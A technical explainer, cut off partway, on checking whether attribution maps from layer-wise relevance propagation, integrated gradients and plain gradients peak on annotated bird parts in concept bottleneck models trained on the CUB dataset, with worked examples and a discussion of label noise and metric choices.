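# Testing whether attribution maps point to the right part of an image: layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and plain gradients

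## What the test compares

An attribution map scores each part of an input, usually the pixels or patches of an image, by how much it contributed to one chosen output of a neural network. Researchers use these maps to see what evidence the network relied on. For most outputs, nobody knows where the evidence should be, so even a plausible map is hard to check. A few outputs are easier to check because they are named after something with a location in the image. If the output is "brown wing", the evidence should be on the wing, and people can mark where the wing is.

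Researchers have run this check on several kinds of map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output's score among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. Integrated gradients (IG) accumulates gradients along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the real image. The plain gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel.

The test compares the peak of an attribution map, the pixel where its value is highest, with a coordinate that the dataset stores for the relevant part of the image. For example, a network might give the concept "brown wing" a score of 0.99 for a photograph of a wren. The test takes the peak of the map for that score and compares it with the coordinate of the wren's wing, which comes from people who clicked on the wing in the same photograph years earlier and knew nothing of the network.

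A person who reads "wing" will assume the network used the wing. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) describe a model that predicts "fracture" or "edema" from an X-ray. The radiologist assumes the model used the features she would have used. If it did not, she may miss something or give weight to something irrelevant. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a concept's local region as a smallest set of input features from which one can fully predict the concept. A click on a wing is a crude approximation of such a region. They argue that a concept's score should depend only on the features in its region. A "red fruit" score that depends on the presence of a fruit bowl may often be correct, but it no longer explains anything.

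### Concept bottleneck models

Most networks have no output called "brown wing". Concept bottleneck models do, which is why much of this testing uses them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea from face and animal recognition: predict a list of human-named concepts first, then predict the class from that list. The model has the form

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)),$$

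where $g$ turns the image $x$ into $k$ concept scores and $f$ turns those scores into a class, such as a species. Nothing else about the image reaches $f$. To build one, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer to $k$ neurons, and add a training loss that ties each neuron to its concept label. On birds, $f$ is a single linear layer.

The design lets a user intervene by correcting a wrong score, such as the one for wing colour, and having $f$ recompute the species. This only makes sense if the score means what its name suggests. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes how it goes wrong. If the "curved beak" score tracks signs of the species elsewhere in the picture, training will have fitted $f$ to use it as species evidence. A person who inspects the beak and corrects the score then gives $f$ a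 number with a different meaning from the one it had in training.

Koh and colleagues train the two parts in three ways. Write $c$ for the true concept labels, $L_C$ for the loss on concepts and $L_Y$ for the loss on the class. Independent training fits each part to the true labels, without reference to the other:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big).$$

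Sequential training keeps the same $\hat{g}$ but fits $f$ to the predicted concepts $\hat{g}(x)$, so that $f$ can adapt to the mistakes $\hat{g}$ makes. Joint training fits both parts at once, with a weight $\lambda$ on the concepts:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

In the localisation test, a map from a concept back to the pixels depends only on $g$. Independent and sequential training share the same $g$, so they should give the same maps. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the distance measure, accordingly reports one concept accuracy, 96.85%, for both.

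Joint training changes $g$, because the class loss now reaches the concept neurons. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, this cut the species error from about 24% to 19.9%. But it can also make a neuron encode more than its concept. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays with a one-concept bottleneck. Predicting the grade from the true value of the tenth concept gave a root mean square error of 0.80. The joint model with a single neuron for that concept reached 0.44, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. That neuron must have carried a good deal of information about the grade that its concept label does not contain. If the same happens on birds, a jointly trained "brown wing" neuron depends partly on the rest of the bird, and a correct map for it should extend beyond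 the wing.

### The birds and their labels

Nearly all of the early work used one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, usually called CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to annotate them. Each photograph has one bounding box, around the whole bird. For each of 15 parts, such as the beak, the nape and each wing, five workers clicked on the part or marked it as hidden. The dataset stores the median of the clicked positions.

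The wing is marked by a single clicked point with no outline, so the 2023 study by Furby and colleagues measured the distance from that point to the peak of the attribution map. Without an outline, it could not check whether the peak fell inside the wing. The point also doesn't show the wing's size. A peak 40 pixels away may be on the wing in a close-up but off the bird in a distant shot.

Workers also answered 28 questions about each bird's appearance, which yield 312 yes-or-no attributes. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) assigns 293 of them to named parts, including 39 to the wing and 40 to the tail. The other 19 concern the bird's size and overall shape. The test is uninformative for them because Raman and colleagues define the local region of such a concept as the entire image, so any model stays within it.

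Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, a large image collection that researchers commonly use to pretrain networks. Koh and colleagues and the 2023 study both used networks pretrained on ImageNet, so their models may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

The raw attributes are noisy because a single worker, usually not a birder, supplied each one. Koh and colleagues note that one worker will call a belly red where another calls it rufous, and they cleaned the labels by majority vote. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs have the attribute "black wing", every crow photograph gets it. They then dropped attributes that were present in fewer than ten species after the vote, which left 112. Most later papers use "the CUB concepts" to mean these 112.

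Labels of this kind are class-level, meaning every image of a species has the same list. Instance-level labels are set separately for each image. The knee X-rays have instance-level labels, since two knees with the same arthritis grade can differ in their bone spurs. Furby and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates the difference with poker. Many different triplets of cards make a "three of a kind", so knowing the hand isn't enough to tell which cards are on the table, and each picture needs its own card labels.

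### When the label is wrong for the photograph

The cleaned dataset gives male and female mallards the same concept list, as Furby and colleagues pointed out in 2023. The male has a green head and the female a mottled brown one, so any concept about head colour is wrong for one sex or the other. Tail concepts are also still marked present when the photograph cuts off the tail or a branch hides it, and then there is nothing in the image for the map to point to.

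Koh and colleagues judged the approximation mostly true, with exceptions for occlusion, sex and age. Saralajew and colleagues later found that the class-level labels agree with the original per-image labels on about 82% of image–concept pairs. They trace the disagreement to hidden parts, majority votes that erase differences of sex and plumage, and worker errors, such as tail concepts ticked for a photograph that shows only a head. Keeping only the answers that workers gave with full certainty discards nearly half the data and raises the agreement only to about 84%, so hesitant workers account for a small part of the disagreement.

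In 64–65% of the conflicts, the worker saw the concept but the class label marks it absent. A localisation test usually looks at concepts labelled present, and for those the relevant conflicts are the other 35–36%, where the class label marks the concept present but the worker did not see it. These make up roughly 6% of all pairs. Their share of the pairs labelled present must be higher, since most labels in the dataset are "absent".

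These labels do more harm in training than in scoring. A network that predicted only the concepts visible in each photograph would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time. The independent model of the 2023 study matched them 96.85% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can get so far above 82% only by recognising the species and filling in its typical concepts, whether or not they are visible. The 82% is only an approximate ceiling because the per-image labels also contain errors, but those errors seem unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 15 points. A very high concept accuracy on this dataset is therefore a reason to suspect that the model's prediction of "brown wing" depends on more than the wing.

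### Three causes of a large distance

Suppose the peak for "brown wing" lands on the wren's breast, 90 pixels from the click. The network may have used the breast. Attributes of the same species occur together, and Ramachandram describes how a trained network's output for throat colour can depend on a patch of wing if the patch predicts the throat well enough. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) show one such case in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and the map for it, made with Grad-CAM, concentrated on the bird's underside. When they removed the head from the image, the probability fell only to 82.7%. This is a single photograph, but the small drop supports the map, because it shows that the forehead hardly affected the output.

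That map would still get a poor distance score. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that people can annotate where an object is but not what a model relied on, since that is internal to the model. A faithful map therefore scores badly whenever the model relies on the object's surroundings.

Alternatively, the network may have used the wing and the map may have put the peak in the wrong place. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and that for "leg color" none of three methods picked out the leg. They concluded that the concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, but they also suspected that existing map methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, which would undercut that conclusion. Their pictures are consistent with either explanation. The agreement of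 the three methods is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems, because all three (plain gradients, IG and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) are built from the same gradients and could share a fault.

The annotation may also be wrong. Wah and colleagues warn that part locations and attributes are more open to error and personal judgement than species names. An annotator may click imprecisely, or the bird may be a female whose label describes the male. Processing can introduce errors even when the clicks are careful. Ramachandram merges the left and right wings into one part by averaging their two points, and if the wings are spread, that average can fall on the body. A peak on the left wing would then count as a miss.

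The faults can also cancel out. If a model relies on the breast but the map wrongly favours the wing, the score is excellent. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that scores of this kind measure agreement with an annotation, not whether the output depends on the annotated region.

In the 2023 study, the average distance for LRP was around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. Any of the three causes, or a mixture of them, could produce a distance like that. Telling them apart requires changing the picture, for instance by blurring the wing, and checking whether the score for "brown wing" falls.

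## Computing the three kinds of map

Each method starts from a single number, which in a concept bottleneck model is the score $s(x)$ of one concept neuron, such as "brown wing", before the sigmoid converts it into a probability. The wren's probability of 0.99 corresponds to $s(x) \approx 4.6$. For ordinary classifiers, Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, likewise start LRP from the class score before the network converts it into a probability.

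Starting from the probability instead would not move the peak of the plain gradient, because the sigmoid multiplies the gradient at every pixel by the same positive factor. It can move the peaks of IG and SmoothGrad, which average gradients over many altered images. The factor is largest for images with a probability near one half and almost zero for those with a probability close to 0 or 1, so the average gives more weight to images with middling probabilities.

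### Gradients, raw and smoothed

The plain gradient gives pixel $i$ the score

$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

One backward pass computes the gradient for all pixels. The gradient measures how much the concept score would change if a pixel changed slightly, which can differ greatly from how much that pixel contributes to the score. Samek and colleagues show this with a linear model, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. The gradient at pixel $i$ is the weight $w_i$, so every photograph gets the same map, wherever the bird is.

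Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value:

$$GI_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the linear model, gradient times input equals $w_i x_i$, the pixel's term in the sum. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the plain gradient a local attribution because it describes the effect of tiny changes to the photograph. It calls gradient times input a global attribution because the product estimates a pixel's effect relative to a fixed value, here zero.

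Because of the multiplication, a pixel whose value is zero scores zero, however the network used it. If the inputs are raw brightness values, a map for "black wing" cannot highlight a truly black feather. Many networks instead receive pixels with an average colour subtracted, so pixels that match the average score zero.

Some researchers take the absolute value of the gradient and call the result a saliency map. Ancona and colleagues left these maps out of their comparison because the absolute value hides whether a pixel counts for or against the output. In a localisation test, the peak of a saliency map can therefore fall on a pixel that lowers the score for "brown wing".

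Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging over $m$ copies of the photograph, each with fresh random noise $\eta^{(k)}$ added:

$$SG_i(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\big(x + \eta^{(k)}\big).$$

The user chooses the strength of the noise and the number of copies. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) note in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that the random error in such averages shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. The same averaging works on LRP maps.

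### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed IG to repair a particular failure of the gradient. A score often rises as a feature appears and then levels off. Once it is level, the gradient is zero, even though the feature is the reason the score is high. This is saturation. IG avoids it because its path starts from an image in which the feature is absent:

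$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\, dt.$$

Here $x'$ is the reference input. The path is a straight line, so every pixel moves from its reference value to its real value at the same rate. With a black reference, the photograph fades in from darkness. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$IG_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

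Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which was more strongly nonlinear.

IG has a property called completeness, which provides a check on the number of steps:

$$\sum_i IG_i(x) = s(x) - s(x').$$

The user adds up the values in the map and compares the total with the difference between the two scores. If they don't match, the sum that approximates the integral needs more steps.

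The reference input should contain no signal and score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend black for image networks. An image of pure noise would also contain no objects, but black gives cleaner edges in the maps. The black image's score needs checking for a concept neuron, since a "black wing" neuron may well respond to blackness. If it does, the map accounts only for the difference between the photograph's score and the black image's score. Like gradient times input, IG also gives black feathers zero attribution, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the photograph matches the reference.

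IG's peak can also fall on a feature's edge. In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores around the rim of each lesion and negative scores inside it. A wing map with that pattern would peak on the wing's outline, away from a click in the middle, even if the network had used the right feature.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015. It assigns the concept neuron a relevance equal to its score, $R = s(x)$, and gives every other neuron in that layer zero. From there down, every neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. If input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and reaches $j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$. The simplest rule, LRP-0, is

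$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + b_j}\, R_j,$$

where $b_j$ is the neuron's bias, a constant that it adds to its inputs. ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, pass relevance through unchanged.

LRP is designed so that the relevance in every layer adds up to $s(x)$, a property called conservation. Samek and colleagues note that this holds only approximately, because the biases absorb some of the relevance, which therefore never reaches the pixels.

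The other rules change how each neuron divides its relevance. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, matching its sign. If a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, LRP-0 divides by almost zero and the shares become very large. The constant shrinks these shares and absorbs some of the neuron's relevance.

LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive connections. With $w^+ = \max(w, 0)$,

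$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+) + b_j + \gamma b_j^+}\, R_j.$$

LRP-αβ divides the positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+ + b_j^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^- + b_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

Some papers write the same rule with a plus sign and $\alpha + \beta = 1$, which makes β negative. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ for sharp heatmaps. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, the rule ignores negative contributions. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that this version is identical to a method other researchers published as Excitation Backprop. LRP-γ approaches this version as γ grows.

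Samek and colleagues justify the 0, ε and γ rules for layers whose inputs are positive, as they are after a ReLU, but subtracting the average colour from an image can make pixel values negative. For the first layer, researchers therefore often use the $w^2$ rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, or the $z^B$ rule, which accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. Another option is the flat rule, which gives every input of a neuron an equal share.

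### Different rules at different depths

Early work used one LRP rule throughout the network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) explains why this works poorly. Using only LRP-0 gives noisy maps in deep networks, while using only LRP-αβ gives clean maps that hardly depend on the output being explained. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the paper's LRP-αβ maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" mark the same areas. On a photograph of a bird, the maps for "brown wing" and "grey forehead" could therefore peak at the same spot, and at least one of them would be wrong.

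The usual remedy is a composite, which applies LRP-ε to the fully connected layers near the output, LRP-αβ to the convolutional layers below them, and the flat or $z^B$ rule to the input layer. The ε rule at the top keeps the map specific to the chosen output, and the αβ rule lower down suppresses the noise. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that maps stopped separating the two animals when they applied LRP-αβ in the upper layers. In a concept bottleneck model, the concept layer is usually the top layer of $g$, so the ε rule belongs there.

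Batch normalisation rescales activations with constants that are fixed after training, so researchers usually merge it into a neighbouring layer before running LRP. If the network predicts that a concept is absent, $s(x)$ is negative. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that LRP-αβ can then reverse the sign of every score in the map, which would put the peak on some of the least relevant pixels. Testing only concepts for which $s(x)$ is positive avoids this.

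### Concept maps from a class output

For networks without concept neurons, concept relevance propagation (CRP) produces concept maps by filtering LRP's backward pass, as Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) describe in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. LRP runs from the class output down to a chosen layer. There CRP keeps the relevance of the neurons that represent the concept, sets the rest to zero, and continues to the pixels. For a neuron $j$ in that layer, the message to input $i$ is

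$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, \delta_j\, R_j,$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 if $j$ belongs to the concept and 0 otherwise. Dreyer and colleagues treat each channel of a convolutional layer as one concept, and a person must work out what it stands for from the images in which it is most relevant. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, extend the two-step idea to IG and to combinations of neurons. In their scheme, the pixel scores for all the concepts together add up to the class output. In a concept bottleneck model, CRP adds little for this test. Each LRP rule is proportional to the relevance it receives, so filtering the species map through the "brown wing" neuron gives that neuron's own LRP map times a constant. The peak is the same as long as the concept counts in favour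 of the species.

### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, apart from the effect of ε. They showed that LRP-ε is ordinary backpropagation, except that it replaces the derivative at each nonlinearity with the ratio of output to input. The derivative and the ratio are both 1 for an active ReLU and both 0 for an inactive one, but they differ sharply for a sigmoid. A sigmoid outputs one half at zero, so the ratio becomes huge for inputs near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that relevance then concentrates on a few features.

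If the ReLU network also has no biases, IG from a zero reference gives the same map. Dimming the photograph then scales every activation by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off and the gradient stays constant along the path. Real networks have biases, so IG usually gives a different map.

Using LRP-0 in every layer of a ReLU network gives the same map as gradient times input, so a study that does this has tested gradient times input. Its result doesn't carry over to a composite of LRP rules, which applies different rules in different layers.

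### Why the peaks otherwise differ

Saturation separates IG from the rest. Take a network with two pixels,

$$s(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.4\,x_2,$$

at the point $(2, 1)$, where the score is 1.4. The first part is Sundararajan and colleagues' own example of saturation. Suppose $x_1$ is on the wing and $x_2$ is on a branch. The score rises with $x_1$ until $x_1$ reaches 1 and is flat after that.

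- **Plain gradient:** at $x_1 = 2$ the score is flat in $x_1$, so the map is $(0,\ 0.4)$. Gradient times input gives the same, because $2 \cdot 0 = 0$ and $1 \cdot 0.4 = 0.4$.
- **IG from zero:** on the first half of the path $x_1$ is below 1 and its gradient is 1. On the second half its gradient is 0. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by $x_1 - 0 = 2$ gives 1. The map is $(1,\ 0.4)$, which adds up to 1.4, as completeness requires.
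- **LRP-0:** the output neuron adds up a bias of 1, a hidden neuron that is currently 0, and 0.4 from $x_2$. The bias absorbs 1, the hidden neuron has nothing to pass on to $x_1$, and the map is $(0,\ 0.4)$.

Only the IG map peaks on the wing, but this result depends on the settings. With 20 steps, $x_1$ gets only 0.9, so the map's total is about 7% short, which the completeness check would detect. With 300 steps, $x_1$ gets 0.993. If the reference were $(1, 0)$, the score would already be flat in $x_1$ at the start of the path, and IG would also return $(0,\ 0.4)$.

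Multiplication by the pixel value separates the plain gradient from most of the others. Take one neuron with three inputs and no bias,

$$s(x) = \text{ReLU}(5x_1 + 2x_2 - 3x_3),$$

at $(1, 3, 2)$. The contributions are 5, 6 and −6, so the score is 5. The gradient is largest at $x_1$, which has the largest weight. But $x_2$ contributes more, because its value is three times as high. LRP with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ considers only the positive contributions, which total 11. It gives $x_1$ the share $5/11$ of the score and $x_2$ the share $6/11$.

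| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4 | $x_1$ |
| Gradient times input, LRP-0, IG from zero | 5 | 6 | −6 | 5 | $x_2$ |
| LRP-γ, $\gamma = 1$ | 3.13 | 3.75 | −1.88 | 5 | $x_2$ |
| LRP-αβ, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 4.55 | 5.45 | −5 | 5 | $x_2$ |
| LRP-αβ, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 2.27 | 2.73 | 0 | 5 | $x_2$ |
| LRP, $w^2$ rule | 3.29 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 5 | $x_1$ |
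| LRP, flat rule | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5 | none |

Like the plain gradient, the $w^2$ rule uses only the weights. In a deep network it normally applies only to the first layer, so the layers above it still direct the relevance to the right area of the image.

Noise affects the peak of a map more than most other properties, because one extreme pixel determines where the peak is. Samek and colleagues attribute the noise to shattered gradients, meaning that the gradient varies more erratically from one input to the next as networks get deeper. The plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP-0 each use a single gradient at a single image, so a stray pixel can become the peak. IG and SmoothGrad reduce this problem by averaging gradients over many images, but they need one backward pass for each image. A full LRP map takes about as much computation as a single backward pass.

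Composite LRP also reduces noise by spreading relevance over neighbouring pixels. If the flat rule covers three convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, each neuron above them spreads its relevance over a patch of 7×7 pixels, with the largest share in the middle. The peak then marks the centre of a region that the network used. This probably helps when the peak is compared with a click in the middle of a wing, whether or not the map is faithful. Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied the flat rule to the whole convolutional part of a network and got a very coarse map that showed roughly where the animal was but no detail of its fur.

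### What transformers change

The rules so far assume that each layer adds up weighted inputs with fixed weights. Vision transformers break this assumption in two places. They cut the image into patches, represent each patch by a vector, and repeatedly update these vectors through attention. In an attention layer, each patch receives a weighted average of value vectors from all the patches:

$$O = AV, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

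Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ all come from the image. The layer therefore multiplies two quantities that depend on the image, the attention weights $A$ and the values $V$.

Gradient times input counts relevance twice when two factors are multiplied. For $y = ab$, $a$ and $b$ each receive $ab$, for a total of $2y$. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the exact discrepancy for a whole attention layer. When the inputs are centred on zero, the discrepancy depends on the covariance between the patch vectors and the matching scores that determine the attention. This covariance is rarely zero because the network computes the scores from the patch vectors.

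Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, which it computes afresh for each input. Ali and colleagues showed that under gradient times input

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $x$ goes into the layer, $y$ comes out, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, only about one part in 100,000 of the total relevance gets through. The reason is that doubling all the inputs hardly changes the normalised output, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero.

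Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants during the backward pass, which makes both layers linear. In code, a few commands stop the gradient at those points, and the relevance is then computed as gradient times input. All the relevance flows through the values, and none reaches the queries. Later papers call this method CP-LRP.

CP-LRP can show which patches supplied information, but it leaves out whatever made the network attend to them. Suppose a transformer uses the bird's head to work out where the wing is. A CP-LRP map could miss the head's part in this. Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP in 2024 to include such effects. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out its rules in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. Where two input-dependent quantities multiply, AttnLRP gives each factor half of the relevance.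 It applies this to the product $AV$ and again to $QK^\top$. Between the two, relevance must pass back through the softmax, from the attention weights $A_i$ to the matching scores $Z_i$ behind them. For this AttnLRP uses a first-order approximation of the softmax:

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i \Big(R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_{i'} R_{A_{i'}}\Big).$$

Layer normalisation passes relevance through unchanged.

You and colleagues compared the two methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much removing a single input changes the output. On BERT, a text transformer they trained to classify film reviews, CP-LRP agreed with these scores better than AttnLRP. Ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and late layers. AttnLRP does better on tests that remove or restore many inputs in order of relevance. Neither result settles which method is better for images, since the leave-one-out comparison used words.

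AttnLRP also has no rules for some newer vision transformers, which merge patches as they go deeper or restrict attention to small windows. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, tried to extend it to five such networks by using ordinary gradients wherever a rule was missing. The total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The maps still did well on localisation tests, because a map that adds up to zero still has a highest point. Good localisation therefore cannot show that a map accounts for the score. Adding up the relevance at each layer can reveal the problem and takes almost no computation. HiLRP supplies rules for the missing operations.

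### Two networks, one function

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should produce the same map for both, a requirement they call implementation invariance. They reason that training can produce either network, depending on the random starting weights, and that a user would not want the explanation to depend on those weights. The plain gradient and IG meet the requirement because they use only derivatives of the function, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies SmoothGrad as another method that meets it. LRP doesn't meet it in general.

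You et al. (2025) showed that AttnLRP's rule for products fails the requirement too. Their example is $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where $y = 24$. If a network computes this as $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the rule splits the relevance equally, giving 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1 x_2$, which is split again, so the map is $(6, 6, 12)$. If the network computes the same function as $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$, the map is $(12, 6, 6)$, and the peak moves from $x_3$ to $x_1$. IG from a zero baseline gives $(8, 8, 8)$ in both cases.

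You and colleagues found the same effect in small image networks with a simplified attention that has no softmax. Without the softmax, the multiplications can be done in either order, and the two orders gave maps that were only partly correlated. They suggest that the problem may also arise in standard attention but do not prove it, and the softmax there prevents the simple regrouping.

The fault is not confined to attention. The saturation example has a twin. For pixel values that are never negative,

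$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.4\,x_2 \;=\; \text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + 0.4\,x_2.$$

At $(2, 1)$, LRP with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ gives the left-hand network the map $(0,\ 0.4)$, since the rest of the score goes to the bias. In the right-hand network, the positive contributions to the output are 2 from $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and 0.4 from $x_2$. LRP splits the whole score of 1.4 in proportion to these, which gives the map $(1.17,\ 0.23)$. The peak moves from the branch to the wing, although the two networks agree on every photograph. IG with a baseline of zero gives $(1,\ 0.4)$ for both.

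LRP-0 also gives $(0,\ 0.4)$ for both. In ReLU networks it equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function, so the objection does not apply to it there. The objection does apply to the rules people prefer in practice, such as LRP-αβ and the composites that contain it. For example, batch normalisation is commonly merged into a neighbouring layer, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged but can change the LRP map. You and colleagues cite earlier work that found that LRP maps depend on how a network implements batch normalisation.

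The choice of method depends largely on what the study compares. If a researcher uses composite LRP to test whether joint training moves the "brown wing" peak away from the wing, a shift could come from a change in what the network computes or only in how it computes it. IG rules out the second explanation, so it is safer for comparing separately trained networks. The problem matters less within a single network with a fixed set of rules, because every concept and photograph passes through the same layers and weights.

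IG also requires the user to make choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews the proofs that IG is the only method with certain desirable properties, and points out that each proof fixes the kind of method and the path in advance. The user still has to choose the reference input, and in the saturation example that choice alone moved the peak. The path also passes through darkened photographs unlike most of the network's training images, and the gradients there may be less reliable. An IG result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference input and number of steps. For an LRP result, the reader needs to know the rule for each layer, how biases were treated and whether batch normalisation was merged first.

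## Measuring the distance from the peak to an annotated point

Furby and colleagues named their measure the distance pointing game after the pointing game, an older test that counts how often the peak of a map falls inside a marked region. Let $A_{ij}$ be the map for concept $j$ in image $i$. Let $Q_{ij}$ hold the annotated point of the part that the concept names, or both points if the part is a wing, leg or eye. Then

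$$p_{ij} = \arg\max_u A_{ij}(u), \qquad D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j)\in T}\ \min_{q\in Q_{ij}} \lVert p_{ij}-q\rVert,$$

where $u$ runs over the pixels and $T$ is the set of image–concept pairs in the test. If every peak landed exactly on the click, $D$ would be zero.

The 2023 paper defines the measure in one sentence, so anyone repeating the test has to choose many details themselves. Some of these choices can change the average distance by tens of pixels.

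### Which concepts and photographs to score

Each concept must first be matched to a part. "Brown wing" belongs to the wing, but size and overall shape belong to no part and must be dropped. Saralajew and colleagues drop these and primary colour, which leaves 101 of the 112 concepts. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) also drops the colours of the upperparts and underparts, which leaves 89. Saralajew and colleagues match the upperparts to the back and crown, and the underparts to the belly and breast. These areas are large, so a correct map for "white underparts" could peak far from either annotated point. Reporting the result with and without the 12 upperparts and underparts concepts would show how much they affect it.

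The dataset flags photographs in which the part is hidden. A program that doesn't check the flag measures the distance to the placeholder coordinate in the file.

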